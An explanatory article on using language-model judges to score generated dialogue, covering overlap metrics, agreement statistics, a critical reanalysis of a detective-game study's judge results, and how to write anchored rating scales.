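# Using a Language Model as Judge to Score Generated Dialogue

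## What a language-model judge is and what its prompt contains

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, prompted to rate or compare texts. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives a text and criteria for judging it, and returns a score or a preference, often with a short explanation. Developers use judges to evaluate dialogue for non-player characters (NPCs), which are game characters controlled by software, and for the simulated patients and negotiating partners used in professional training. In both settings a model may write the lines during the conversation, so an editor has no finished script to check, and having people read a large enough sample is slow and expensive.

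*Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025) describes *The Interview*, a small voice-based detective game in which the player questions two murder suspects, Sarah and Mark. GPT-4o generates their lines during play. Sarah is guilty and evasive, while Mark, her lover, confesses falsely. To compare two ways of prompting these characters, Figueiredo and Elumeze had the same model rate the output on three scales from 1 to 4.

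### Why word overlap fails for dialogue

If the player asks Sarah where she was on the night of the murder, she can lie, take offence, change the subject or pass the question to Mark, and any of these may make a good line. Older automatic metrics have no way of allowing for this, because they compare a generated text with a reference text that a person wrote. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation. For each length n, usually from one word to four, it computes the precision P_n: the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. It then combines the precisions:

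BLEU = b · exp(Σ β_n log P_n)

Here b is a penalty for very short outputs and the β_n are weights, usually equal. The formula amounts to a geometric mean, so a single precision of zero makes the score zero unless the user adds a smoothing term.

That is tolerable in translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to share words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the problem in conversation. One speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the model's reply scores 0. Liu and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 and measured how well the metrics correlated with the ratings, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall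 together and 0 means no such relation. A two-word version of BLEU reached 0.36 on Twitter conversations and 0.04 on technical support chat. Ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on which replies were good, and the metric failed to identify them.

*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) later reported an even worse result, a correlation of −0.88 between four-word BLEU and human evaluation on one standard test set, so higher overlap went with lower human ratings. Overlap scores are also easy to inflate. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) joined the ten most common tokens in a dialogue collection into one string and used it as every response. The string scored 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model on F-1, another overlap score.

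### From learned metrics to prompted judges

Researchers next trained models to do the scoring. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) presents ADEM, a model trained on human ratings to predict a reply's score. Its scores correlated far better with human judgments than word-overlap scores did, but it still required a reference reply and a set of human ratings for training.

Mehri and Eskenazi's metric, USR, scores a reply without comparing it to a reference. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on dialogue and took two kinds of signal from it. The first, a proxy for naturalness, is how probable RoBERTa makes each word of a reply when that word is masked. The second, a proxy for relevance and interest, is the probability that the reply belongs to its conversation rather than a random one. They used human ratings of six qualities only to set the weights for combining the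 signals. Annotators marked with a 0 or a 1 whether they could understand a reply and whether it drew on a fact supplied with the conversation. They scored its naturalness, its fit with what came before and its interest from 1 to 3, and its overall quality from 1 to 5. On one of two dialogue collections, USR correlated with overall quality at 0.42, compared with 0.22 for four-word BLEU and 0.72 between human annotators. Mehri and Eskenazi advised using USR alongside human evaluation and never as proof that one system beats another. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) reuse all six qualities for training simulations in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*.

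To score a new quality, USR needs a suitable signal from a trained model, while a prompted judge needs a new sentence in its prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this approach and were the first to test it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including roleplay. Each question has a follow-up, so the model has to sustain a short conversation. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4, as judge, agreed with the human verdict in 85% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in 81%. The frequent claim that language-model judges agree with people over 80% of the time comes from this result.

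The figure leaves out ties. When Zheng and colleagues counted them, along with cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, agreement on the first question fell to 66%. By the same count, people agreed with each other in 63% of cases, and random guessing would give 33%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. It is probably nearer the low end when a developer compares two prompts for the same character. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge could reach a fair level of agreement without assessing content.

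All the models in the 2023 study, including GPT-4, have long been superseded. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) already treated GPT-4's stored scores as out of date and replaced them. The 85% agreement was measured with a 2023 model judging 2023 answers, so anyone using a current model has to measure agreement again.

### One line scored in different ways

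Suppose the player asks Sarah where she was when the victim died, and the game produces this reply: "Working late, like everyone. Ask Mark, he never forgets a thing."

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives this line and the conversation that led to it, and returns a number, such as 7 out of 10. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used for this lists some factors to consider, such as relevance, creativity and depth, but doesn't explain the difference between a 7 and a 6. In pairwise comparison, the judge also receives a second line, perhaps "I was at home and I have nothing to add", and picks the better one or declares a tie. Rubric scoring is usually pointwise scoring with the criteria and score levels written out. A rubric for Sarah might have a criterion called relevance to role, with four levels and a description of each, called an anchor. The anchor for level 4 might read "answers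 as this suspect would, and protects her secret". If the judge decides that the line fits this anchor, it returns 4 for relevance to role. It also gives a separate score for every other criterion.

Pairwise comparison suits small differences, and Lu and colleagues cite comparative work in which it matched human annotations better than pointwise scoring did. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. For each question, ten versions of a character need 45 pairwise comparisons but only ten pointwise scores. A win also does not show that the winner is good. Pointwise scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. In MT-Bench, the gap between the formats was small. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single scores into preferences, these also agreed with people in 85% of non-tied cases, though they produced more ties.

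### The parts of a scoring prompt

Li and colleagues divide a scoring prompt into four parts, one of them optional. Applied to Sarah's line, the division looks like this:

| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The job and the output format | Rate the suspect's last line; write brief feedback, then a whole number from 1 to 4 |
| Text to be judged | The reply and what led to it | The conversation so far, the player's question, Sarah's answer |
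| Reference answer (optional) | A reply of known quality | A line that the game's writer would accept at this point |
| Rubric | Criteria and described score levels | Relevance to role, with an anchor for each score |

The fixed output format lets a script extract the score. In the template that Li and colleagues adapted, the feedback comes before the score.

The amount of context in the prompt affects how well the judge can assess the text. Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns of a conversation into separate prompts, and GPT-4 had trouble locating the earlier reply it was supposed to assess. Showing the whole conversation in one prompt greatly reduced the problem. For a suspect's dialogue, the prompt also needs the relevant facts of the case, because without Sarah's background the judge cannot distinguish a lie that fits her role from a plain contradiction.

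Reference answers help most where there is one right answer. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. In open dialogue, a reference can cause the same problem as BLEU, since a judge may mark down a good reply for differing from the reference. Adding a top-scoring reference also changed GPT-4o's score on roughly 46% of the replies in two benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined. Some prompts also include worked examples, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists alongside references and rubrics as a way to guide the judge. But while testing a financial assistant, Li and colleagues found that one example of a 4-point reply shifted the scores of unrelated replies.

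### The statistics of agreement

Studies of judges use a few statistics to compare scores, and the choice of statistic affects how good a judge looks. In the examples below, a rater is a person who reads the dialogue and scores it without playing.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. If a rater gives four lines of dialogue 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, Spearman is 1 because the order is identical. Pearson is 0.89 because the judge's last score is too high for the pairs of scores to fall on a straight line.

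Neither correlation changes if the judge scores every line higher by the same amount. If the rater gives three lines 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, both correlations are 1, even though the two never give the same score. Intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the lines, can reflect this offset. In the example, the variance between lines is 1 and the variance due to the judge's higher level is 0.5, so the absolute-agreement version gives 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The consistency version ignores the offset and gives 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias. A common guideline, set out in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, treats values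 below 0.5 as poor and values above 0.75 as good. On real judge data, the two kinds of statistic can be fairly close. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and judge ratings of how guarded a model's replies were had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 and an intraclass correlation of 0.51.

Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as "in character" and "out of character". It corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that chance would produce:

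κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If a rater and a judge each call five of ten lines in character and agree on eight of the ten, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If each instead calls nine lines in character and they reject different ones, they still agree on eight, but chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. Such lopsided scores are common when most dialogue is acceptable. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports two human raters with 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.00, and attributes the result to this kind of imbalance. Basic kappa also penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 4 and 1, which is why Mehri and Eskenazi preferred correlation for ordered ratings.

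Cliff's delta compares two groups of scores, such as those from two prompt designs. Across all pairs with one score from each group, it is the share in which the first group's score is higher minus the share in which it is lower, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If the first group's scores are 2, 3 and 4 and the second's are 1, 3 and 3, the first group's score is higher in five of the nine pairs, lower in two and equal in two, so delta is (5 − 2)/9 = 0.33. Figueiredo and Elumeze report their differences as Cliff's delta and label a delta of −0.24 small.

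### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same score each time it receives the same prompt, and valid if the score measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. Papers on judges use the terms loosely, so it helps to check which quantity a paper has measured. For instance, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) classifies accuracy, kappa and Spearman correlation under validity, then treats validity as one component of reliability.

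A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their Pearson correlations with the average of nine human annotators were only 0.28 and 0.34, and LLaMA-3-8B scored 23 points too high on average. The annotators were almost unanimous, so disagreement among them does not explain the judges' poor agreement with them. Both judges are small and dated, so the low correlations are weak evidence about stronger models. Still, no one could have detected the poor agreement from the high repeat rates alone. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accordingly makes consistency a preliminary check and compares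 a judge with people only after the judge has passed it.

Chen and colleagues test validity more directly. A judge that always gave the same verdict would be perfectly stable, so they check whether verdicts change when they should. They used scientific claims that may overreach the evidence. Judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that left the right answer unchanged, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that changed the right answer. Detective fiction is very different from scientific claims, but the test is easy to adapt. One could rewrite Sarah's line so that she confesses outright, and see whether her score for relevance to role falls.

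Most studies rely instead on convergent validity, or correlation with an accepted measure of the same thing, usually human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may be unsound, because researchers often give annotators vague instructions or define the same criterion differently. The correlation also depends on who the annotators are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and a panel of three experts predicted them no better than the judge did.

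## A worked protocol: scoring the suspects in a detective game

Figueiredo and Elumeze studied *The Interview* twice, first with human players and then with a judge that scored its dialogue. The game has three NPCs: two suspects, Sarah and Mark, and the Interviewer, a detective partner who introduces the case and listens to the player's theories. Both studies examined how tightly a prompt should control these characters. But each study compared a different pair of prompts, so their results can't confirm each other.

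### Ten players and two prompts

Figueiredo and Elumeze first tried the game on five people, who met most of the generated dialogue only near the end. The researchers then moved the interrogations earlier and replaced typing with speech. In the main study, ten university students each played two versions for about 30 minutes, with a five-minute break between them. The high-constraint version's prompt gave GPT-4o detailed traits, rules of behaviour and story limits for each character. One rule made a suspect highly cooperative if the player used a phrase such as "we believe you". The low-constraint version's prompt gave only a general description of each character's role and personality. Five students started with each version, and none knew how the two differed.

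After each session, the players rated 28 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight statements were about how believable the characters were, eight about engagement and immersion, six about consistent behaviour, and six about technical problems such as delays. The average rating was 4.28 for the high-constraint version and 4.07 for the low-constraint version. The p-value was .36, so a gap this large would be unsurprising if the prompts made no difference. After Figueiredo and Elumeze corrected for testing 28 statements, no single statement showed a reliable difference.

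The widest gap was on "I noticed repetitive or unnatural content", where the high-constraint version averaged 3.43 and the low-constraint version 2.57. Figueiredo and Elumeze give a Cliff's delta of −0.39 and call it small. Under the conventional cut-offs listed in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a delta is small from 0.147 to 0.33 and medium from there to 0.474, which would make this one medium. The result also seems to come from only seven answers, because seven is the only number of whole-number ratings, up to ten, that can average 3.43. Three of the ten players probably skipped the question.

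This statement also shows a problem with the overall average, which combines complaints, such as that the content was repetitive, with praise, such as that the game adapted well. Figueiredo and Elumeze do not say whether they reversed the scores for complaints before averaging, so it is unclear whether 4.28 is a better result than 4.07.

With ten players, a standard paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about one standard deviation, which is large. In their discussion of limits, Figueiredo and Elumeze accordingly describe the result as evidence against large differences, not as proof that the versions are equivalent. But in their conclusion they call players "largely indifferent to hidden refinements", which a test with ten first-time players can't establish.

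The players did describe the versions differently. They called the high-constraint version "steady" and "accurate", though sometimes "on-rails", and the low-constraint version "livelier" but at times confusing. Many of their comments had nothing to do with the prompts. One player kept missing the instruction about which button to press to talk, and several expected the Interviewer to act as a guide. Players most enjoyed questioning the suspects. Figueiredo and Elumeze conclude that delays, unclear speech and navigation problems masked the effect of the prompts.

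Questionnaires may miss some real differences in dialogue. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) had 33 people interrogate a suspect called Adrian Gale in two versions of a game, for 20 minutes each. In one version, a single model improvised from a long prompt. In the other, a tree of prewritten facts determined what Adrian could reveal at each point. None of the nine questionnaire items showed a significant difference, but the game logs did. In the single-model version, 17.80% of responses contained an invention that damaged the mystery, compared with 6.27% in the version with the tree. Ten players also got a full confession from the single model before they had seen the whole story, and nobody did in the other version.

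The players had not read the prewritten story, so they could not recognise an invented alibi. The two versions also had different plots and interfaces, so the prompting may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into similar ratings. Figueiredo and Elumeze recorded their sessions but report no comparable count of errors, so the two versions of *The Interview* could have differed in ways the players did not notice.

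### What the judge scored

For the second study, Figueiredo and Elumeze kept the high-constraint prompt, dropped the low-constraint one and added a new design that stores each character's traits and rules in JSON, a text format that organises data into named fields. When the player speaks, one part of the system searches the conversation history and a database of background facts for relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Another part checks the character's current state and selects the rules that apply. The system then combines the passages and rules into a prompt for GPT-4o.

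Figueiredo and Elumeze wrote 60 scripted interactions, 20 for each character. Each design produced two independent responses to every one, which makes 240 responses in all. GPT-4o then acted as judge, at a temperature of 0, and used three scales from 1 to 4:

- Variation is how much the two responses to the same input differ.
- Relevance is how well a response fits the character's role and the story.
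- Hallucination is scored in reverse, so a higher score means fewer contradictions.

They averaged the judge's scores for the two responses. That works for relevance and hallucination, which the judge can score from a single response. They do not explain how the judge could score variation for each response separately, since variation is a difference between the two. Players would also have trouble noticing variation, because they normally hear only one answer to a question unless they ask it again or replay the game.

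To guard against judge bias, Figueiredo and Elumeze randomised the prompts, neutralised the labels and fixed the temperature, presumably so that the order of the items, the names of the designs and random sampling would not affect the scores. They describe these precautions in one sentence and don't specify what they shuffled or which labels they replaced, so another team would have to guess.

### The pooled results

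The older, high-constraint prompt averaged higher on every scale. In the table, SD is the standard deviation, and a negative delta means the high-constraint prompt tended to score higher.

| Scale | High-constraint prompt, mean (SD) | JSON-plus-retrieval design, mean (SD) | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 3.08 (0.28) | 2.83 (0.38) | −0.24 |
| Relevance | 3.28 (0.67) | 2.93 (0.25) | −0.22 |
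| Hallucination (higher is better) | 3.33 (0.75) | 3.17 (0.42) | −0.04 |

The differences in variation and relevance were statistically significant, with p-values below .01, though both effects were small. The difference in hallucination was negligible.

The standard deviations also suggest how the judge used the scale. Suppose the judge gave the high-constraint prompt 55 scores of 3 and five of 4, and gave the new design 50 scores of 3 and ten of 2. These scores would reproduce both means, both standard deviations and the delta to two decimal places. Figueiredo and Elumeze do not publish the individual scores, so this is a reconstruction, but the match is close enough to make it likely. If it is right, the judge gave a 3 in 105 of 120 cases, and the significant result comes from the other 15. A four-point scale used this way can separate two designs statistically while giving very little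 information about most of the dialogue.

### Did the Interviewer improve?

Figueiredo and Elumeze emphasize differences between the characters more than the pooled scores. Their main finding is that the new design made the Interviewer more stable and the suspects less believable. They conclude that a game should control its quest-giver tightly and leave its suspects room to improvise. This principle is plausible, but the published numbers give it little support.

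For the suspects, they report that average variation fell from 3.20 under the high-constraint prompt to 2.75 under the new design, and relevance from 3.50 to 2.85. They call these effects medium. The main text has no corresponding averages for the Interviewer.

It is also unclear which suspects the figures cover. The sentence reporting them mentions both Mark and Sarah, but shortly afterwards Figueiredo and Elumeze write that suspects, as secondary characters, showed only negligible differences. Their summary table lists the loss under Mark and a neutral effect with "minor clarity gains" under Sarah. It also describes Sarah's part as supporting and her lines as filler, although she is the murderer.

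The missing averages can be estimated. Each character accounts for a third of the interactions, so the Interviewer's mean is three times the pooled mean, minus Mark's and Sarah's means. If the published figures cover both suspects, the Interviewer's mean variation under the high-constraint prompt was 3 × 3.08 − 2 × 3.20 = 2.84.

If the figures cover Mark alone, Sarah's mean is unknown. The table below assumes she scored 3 under both designs, in line with the "neutral effect" in the summary. A different constant score for Sarah would shift both of the Interviewer's means equally and leave the change between them the same.

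| What the published figures cover | Scale | Interviewer, high-constraint | Interviewer, JSON-plus-retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both suspects | Variation | 2.84 | 2.99 | +0.15 |
| Both suspects | Relevance | 2.84 | 3.09 | +0.25 |
| Mark alone | Variation | 3.04 | 2.74 | −0.30 |
| Mark alone | Relevance | 3.34 | 2.94 | −0.40 |

These changes are calculated from rounded averages, not reported by Figueiredo and Elumeze. Rounding could shift each change by about 0.05, too little to reverse its direction. So the Interviewer either gained slightly from the new design or lost a larger amount, depending on what one ambiguous sentence means.

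The standard deviations suggest that the figures cover Mark alone. For both suspects to average 3.20 on variation while the Interviewer averaged about 2.84, the judge must have given at least eight scores of 4 and three scores of 2. The standard deviation would then be at least 0.42, or 0.29 if half points were allowed, but the reported value is 0.28. If the figures are Mark's, four of the five scores of 4 in the earlier reconstruction belong to him, and the reported values are consistent. In that case, the Interviewer's scores got worse, unless Sarah's fell enough to account for the loss.

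The word "stable" is also a problem. A character scores higher on the variation scale when it gives two different responses to the same input, so a more stable Interviewer should score lower. If the figures cover both suspects, the Interviewer became more relevant but also more varied. If they cover only Mark, and Sarah's scores did not change, the Interviewer became more stable but less relevant. Neither result is the simple gain in reliability that the conclusion describes.

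The best evidence for stability is that the standard deviations of the judge's relevance and hallucination scores, pooled across all three characters, were much smaller under the new design. Figueiredo and Elumeze publish no hallucination scores for individual characters, although contradictions from the Interviewer are what they hope to prevent.

The claim about the suspects has a similar gap. The judge had no scale for believability. Figueiredo and Elumeze infer from lower scores for variation and relevance that Mark became less believable. The players had answered eight questions about believability, but they never met the version of Mark that the new design produced.

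### The missing anchors

Figueiredo and Elumeze describe their scales as anchored, but they do not print the anchors or the judge's prompt, so readers cannot tell what separated a 2 from a 3 in relevance, or a 3 from a 4 in variation.

*Fuzzy, Symbolic, and Contextual* (Figueiredo, 2025), an earlier study that used GPT-4o to judge 255 responses from a tutoring system, printed its whole prompt, as the detective-game study could have done. The prompt has five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, with descriptions only for 1, 3 and 5. For responsiveness, the tutor scores 1 for ignoring what the learner says, 3 for acknowledging the learner but hardly adapting, and 5 for adjusting its tone, content or pace to the learner's cues. The judge has to give the scores before the explanation.

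Readers can question that prompt because it is public. One criterion rewards structured techniques such as analogies and labelled steps, which are close to what the tutoring system was designed to produce, so it is unsurprising that the full system averaged 4.72 on this criterion and a plain prompt 3.24. Readers cannot examine the *Interview* scales this way.

The tutoring study also used separate models, with LLaMA 3.1-8B writing the tutor's lines and GPT-4o judging them. In *The Interview*, GPT-4o judged its own lines, so the scores may reflect self-preference. Since GPT-4o wrote for both designs, this bias would not automatically favour one of them, but it could still raise all the scores or help whichever design let GPT-4o write more in its usual style.

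The missing wording matters most for the hallucination scale, because a judge told only to look for contradictions might penalise Sarah's lies and Mark's false confession.

Rahmati and Zhao had to solve the same problem before counting errors in their logs. They defined a hallucination as a break with the prewritten story or the game's logic, so an ordinary lie did not qualify. When Adrian invented a visit to a 24-hour depot, they counted it as an error because the game contained no such place and no evidence that could disprove the alibi. They also counted responses in which Adrian changed established facts, accepted false evidence from the player or stepped out of character. They did not count harmless invented details, such as a hobby, or true facts that Adrian revealed too early, which they treated as a pacing problem.

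A judge could follow rules like these if its prompt included them and the facts of the case. Figueiredo and Elumeze may have supplied both, but we can't check without the prompt. The negligible difference in hallucination could mean that the two designs were equally consistent, or that the judge could not tell a planned lie from a mistake.

### How far the results can be used

Figueiredo and Elumeze call the judge's scores "design probes" rather than ground truth, and write that such scoring cannot replace playtesting. A probe in this sense takes little effort and helps developers find places where a design may be failing, so they know what to test with people.

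They also warn that a language-model judge may prefer regular, structured text and undervalue creative departures. This bias would have favored the JSON-plus-retrieval design, which still scored lower on all three scales, so it can't explain the result. If the bias was present, the true gap was probably larger. They add that differences in how well the retrieval system or the JSON rules suited each character could have affected the scores.

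Their other reservations concern the players, who were students trying the game for the first time. New players may value consistency because it helps them orient themselves, and come to want variety later. Figueiredo and Elumeze describe the group as infrequent to moderate players and say that 40% played games at least monthly. But their table of participants lists four people who played once a month and three who played more often, which makes 70%.

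The study would have benefited most from checking the judge against the players. Players compared the high-constraint prompt with a low-constraint one, while the judge compared it with a more structured one, so these data can't show whether the judge and players agree. Figueiredo and Elumeze could have had the judge score lines from the low-constraint version, or had the ten players try the more structured one. For future work, they suggest adding human raters and measuring how well players find clues and spot contradictions.

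They also present the judge study as replicable, and rerunning the script is easier than recruiting more players. But OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o in its standard API on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Most teams will then have to use a different judge, and a different model to write any new lines. Those teams will also need the 60 scripted inputs and the anchors from Figueiredo and Elumeze, because a new judge with new anchors would be measuring something else.

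## Writing an anchored rating scale

An anchored rating scale attaches a description, called an anchor, to each score, and the rater picks the description that best fits the text. The anchors of *The Interview* are unpublished, so a developer who copies its protocol has to write new ones. *RubriX* (2026) notes that a language-model judge has to process the whole scale for every text, so more levels and longer descriptions add to the computation for each rating.

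### What is not an anchored scale

The player questionnaire for *The Interview* used a Likert scale. Labels such as "strongly agree" describe how far a player agrees with a statement, so each player must decide how believable a suspect has to be to earn a 4. Judge prompts that ask only for a number between a minimum and a maximum, like one in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), give even less guidance. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning* warns that people use categories in their own ways when they lack clear, shared definitions.

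Some papers use "anchor" to mean an example text with a fixed score. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) had twelve language models write sets of analogies and grade one another's work from 1 to 10. Each grading prompt included the same reference set, which counted as a 7 on every criterion. Nordfors did not describe what each score meant, partly because a detailed rubric would have taught the models how to write a winning entry. The fixed example more than doubled the gap between the eight strongest models and the four weakest, relative to the spread of the scores, but did not separate the models within either group.

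The anchoring effect in psychology, which is different from anchoring a rating scale, is a bias in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, shuffled the items for their human raters partly to reduce this bias.

### Where anchored scales come from

Anchored scales began in staff appraisal. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed marking the points on a scale with examples of behaviour, an approach later known as behaviourally anchored rating scales. They developed it with head nurses, who had to rate the nurses under them.

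Groups of head nurses first listed the qualities that mattered and wrote examples of high, acceptable and low performance for each. A second group, not told which quality each example was written for, assigned each one to the quality it seemed to illustrate. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back. They dropped any example that the second group often assigned to a different quality. Judges then scored the remaining examples. Smith and Kendall discarded those whose scores varied widely and placed the rest on the scale at their average score. Sprecher (1965), in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, applied the idea to engineers and used factor analysis to split job performance into components.

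A developer who writes four anchors without help and pastes them into a prompt skips both of Smith and Kendall's tests, and may not notice if the wording misleads raters. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found that common labels sounded more negative than people believed, which pushed ratings towards the high end.

### How many levels

A scale from 1 to 4 has no midpoint, so the judge must put every reply in the better or the worse half, and the line between 2 and 3 works as a pass mark. The judge can't choose the middle whenever a reply is hard to place. This helps because middle scores seem to be the least repeatable. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), one model scored the accuracy of responses from 0 to 10, and a second model scored a sample of them again. The second model kept 91% of the high-scoring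 responses in the high range. It kept only 46% of the middling ones in the middle, moving 37% up and 17% down.

Removing the midpoint, though, forces the judge to score a middling reply 2 or 3 even when neither clearly fits, so uncertainty that would have shown up as a middle score becomes noise around the pass mark. Ratings on an even scale can also cluster at one level, as they probably did on the variation scale in *The Interview*. To spread out ratings on a five-point scale, *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual on staff selection, recommends wording the second and fourth phrases closer in meaning to the middle one than to the extremes. By the same logic, if nearly every reply gets a 3, the anchors for 2 and 4 are probably too extreme.

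Writers disagree about how few levels are enough. *Creating appropriate rating scales* (Bolton and Brace, 2022) points out that graded scales are more sensitive to differences than yes/no questions. But *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (Willison, 2024) passes on advice to avoid scores from 1 to 5 from Hamel Husain, who writes about testing AI products. Husain recommends having a domain expert answer yes or no and explain each answer in a written critique.

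*ResearchRubrics* (2025) gives some support to the simpler format. Experts and three model judges decided whether long research reports satisfied, partially satisfied or failed each criterion. The researchers measured agreement between the experts and the models with an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts, where 1 is perfect. Scores were 0.53–0.57 with three levels and 0.72–0.76 when "partially satisfied" was merged into "not satisfied". Part of this gain is automatic, because merging two levels removes every disagreement between them. The three systems that wrote the reports ranked in the same order either way, so the third level added little to that comparison. A third level would matter more to someone editing a game, who needs to know whether a line nearly works or ruins the scene.

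Judges and experts are also known to disagree about partial success. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found its judges stricter than human experts, probably because the two interpreted partly met criteria differently. An anchor should therefore specify the score for partial success.

Using more than four or five levels may add little information. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ratings fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), better responses nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but worse ones scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. The judges in both cases are old by now, but even a judge that could use ten levels would need ten anchors that someone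 can tell apart.

### The study of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

In January 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the range of numbers on a rating scale affects agreement between people and models. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and the conversations of MT-Bench. Twelve graduate students and six models scored all 150 items on three scales, presented in random order. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral-7B. The researchers averaged the scores within each panel and calculated the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation between the two sets of averages.

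| Scale | All six benchmarks | MT-Bench only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, which is the result in the paper's title. On MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to game dialogue, 0–10 did best and agreement was much lower on every scale, but with only 25 items, that order could be due to chance. The overall dip at 0–10 may also be partly due to a few of the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93.

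Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's scores on one range with its own scores on the others, and found an average agreement of 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. A team that moves from a ten-point to a four-point scale therefore can't convert its old dialogue scores by arithmetic and has to score the old lines again.

The study did not test a 1–4 scale. It also allowed fractional scores on every range, so a rater who wanted a midpoint on the 0–5 scale could give 2.5. It measured the effect of the numerical range, but not how many separate levels a scale should have or whether removing the midpoint helps.

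### How much detail to write

Detailed instructions seemed to add little in 2024 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and other judges on eight benchmark datasets. The tests compared four prompts with increasing amounts of instruction. Adding detailed rubrics improved the overall correlation with human ratings by at most 4%, although some individual qualities may have gained more. For many qualities, the text's predictability to the model correlated better with human ratings than the model's prompted score did.

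Later studies found larger effects, in both directions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a Llama 3.1 model and concluded that score descriptions and reference answers were essential for agreement with people. Asking the judge to reason step by step added little once the criteria were detailed. In *ResearchRubrics*, adding short examples to the criteria raised F1 scores by 0.01 to 0.04, but having a language model expand and rephrase the same criteria lowered them by 0.15 to 0.22. The researchers think the longer wording shifted the meaning and emphasis of the experts' criteria.

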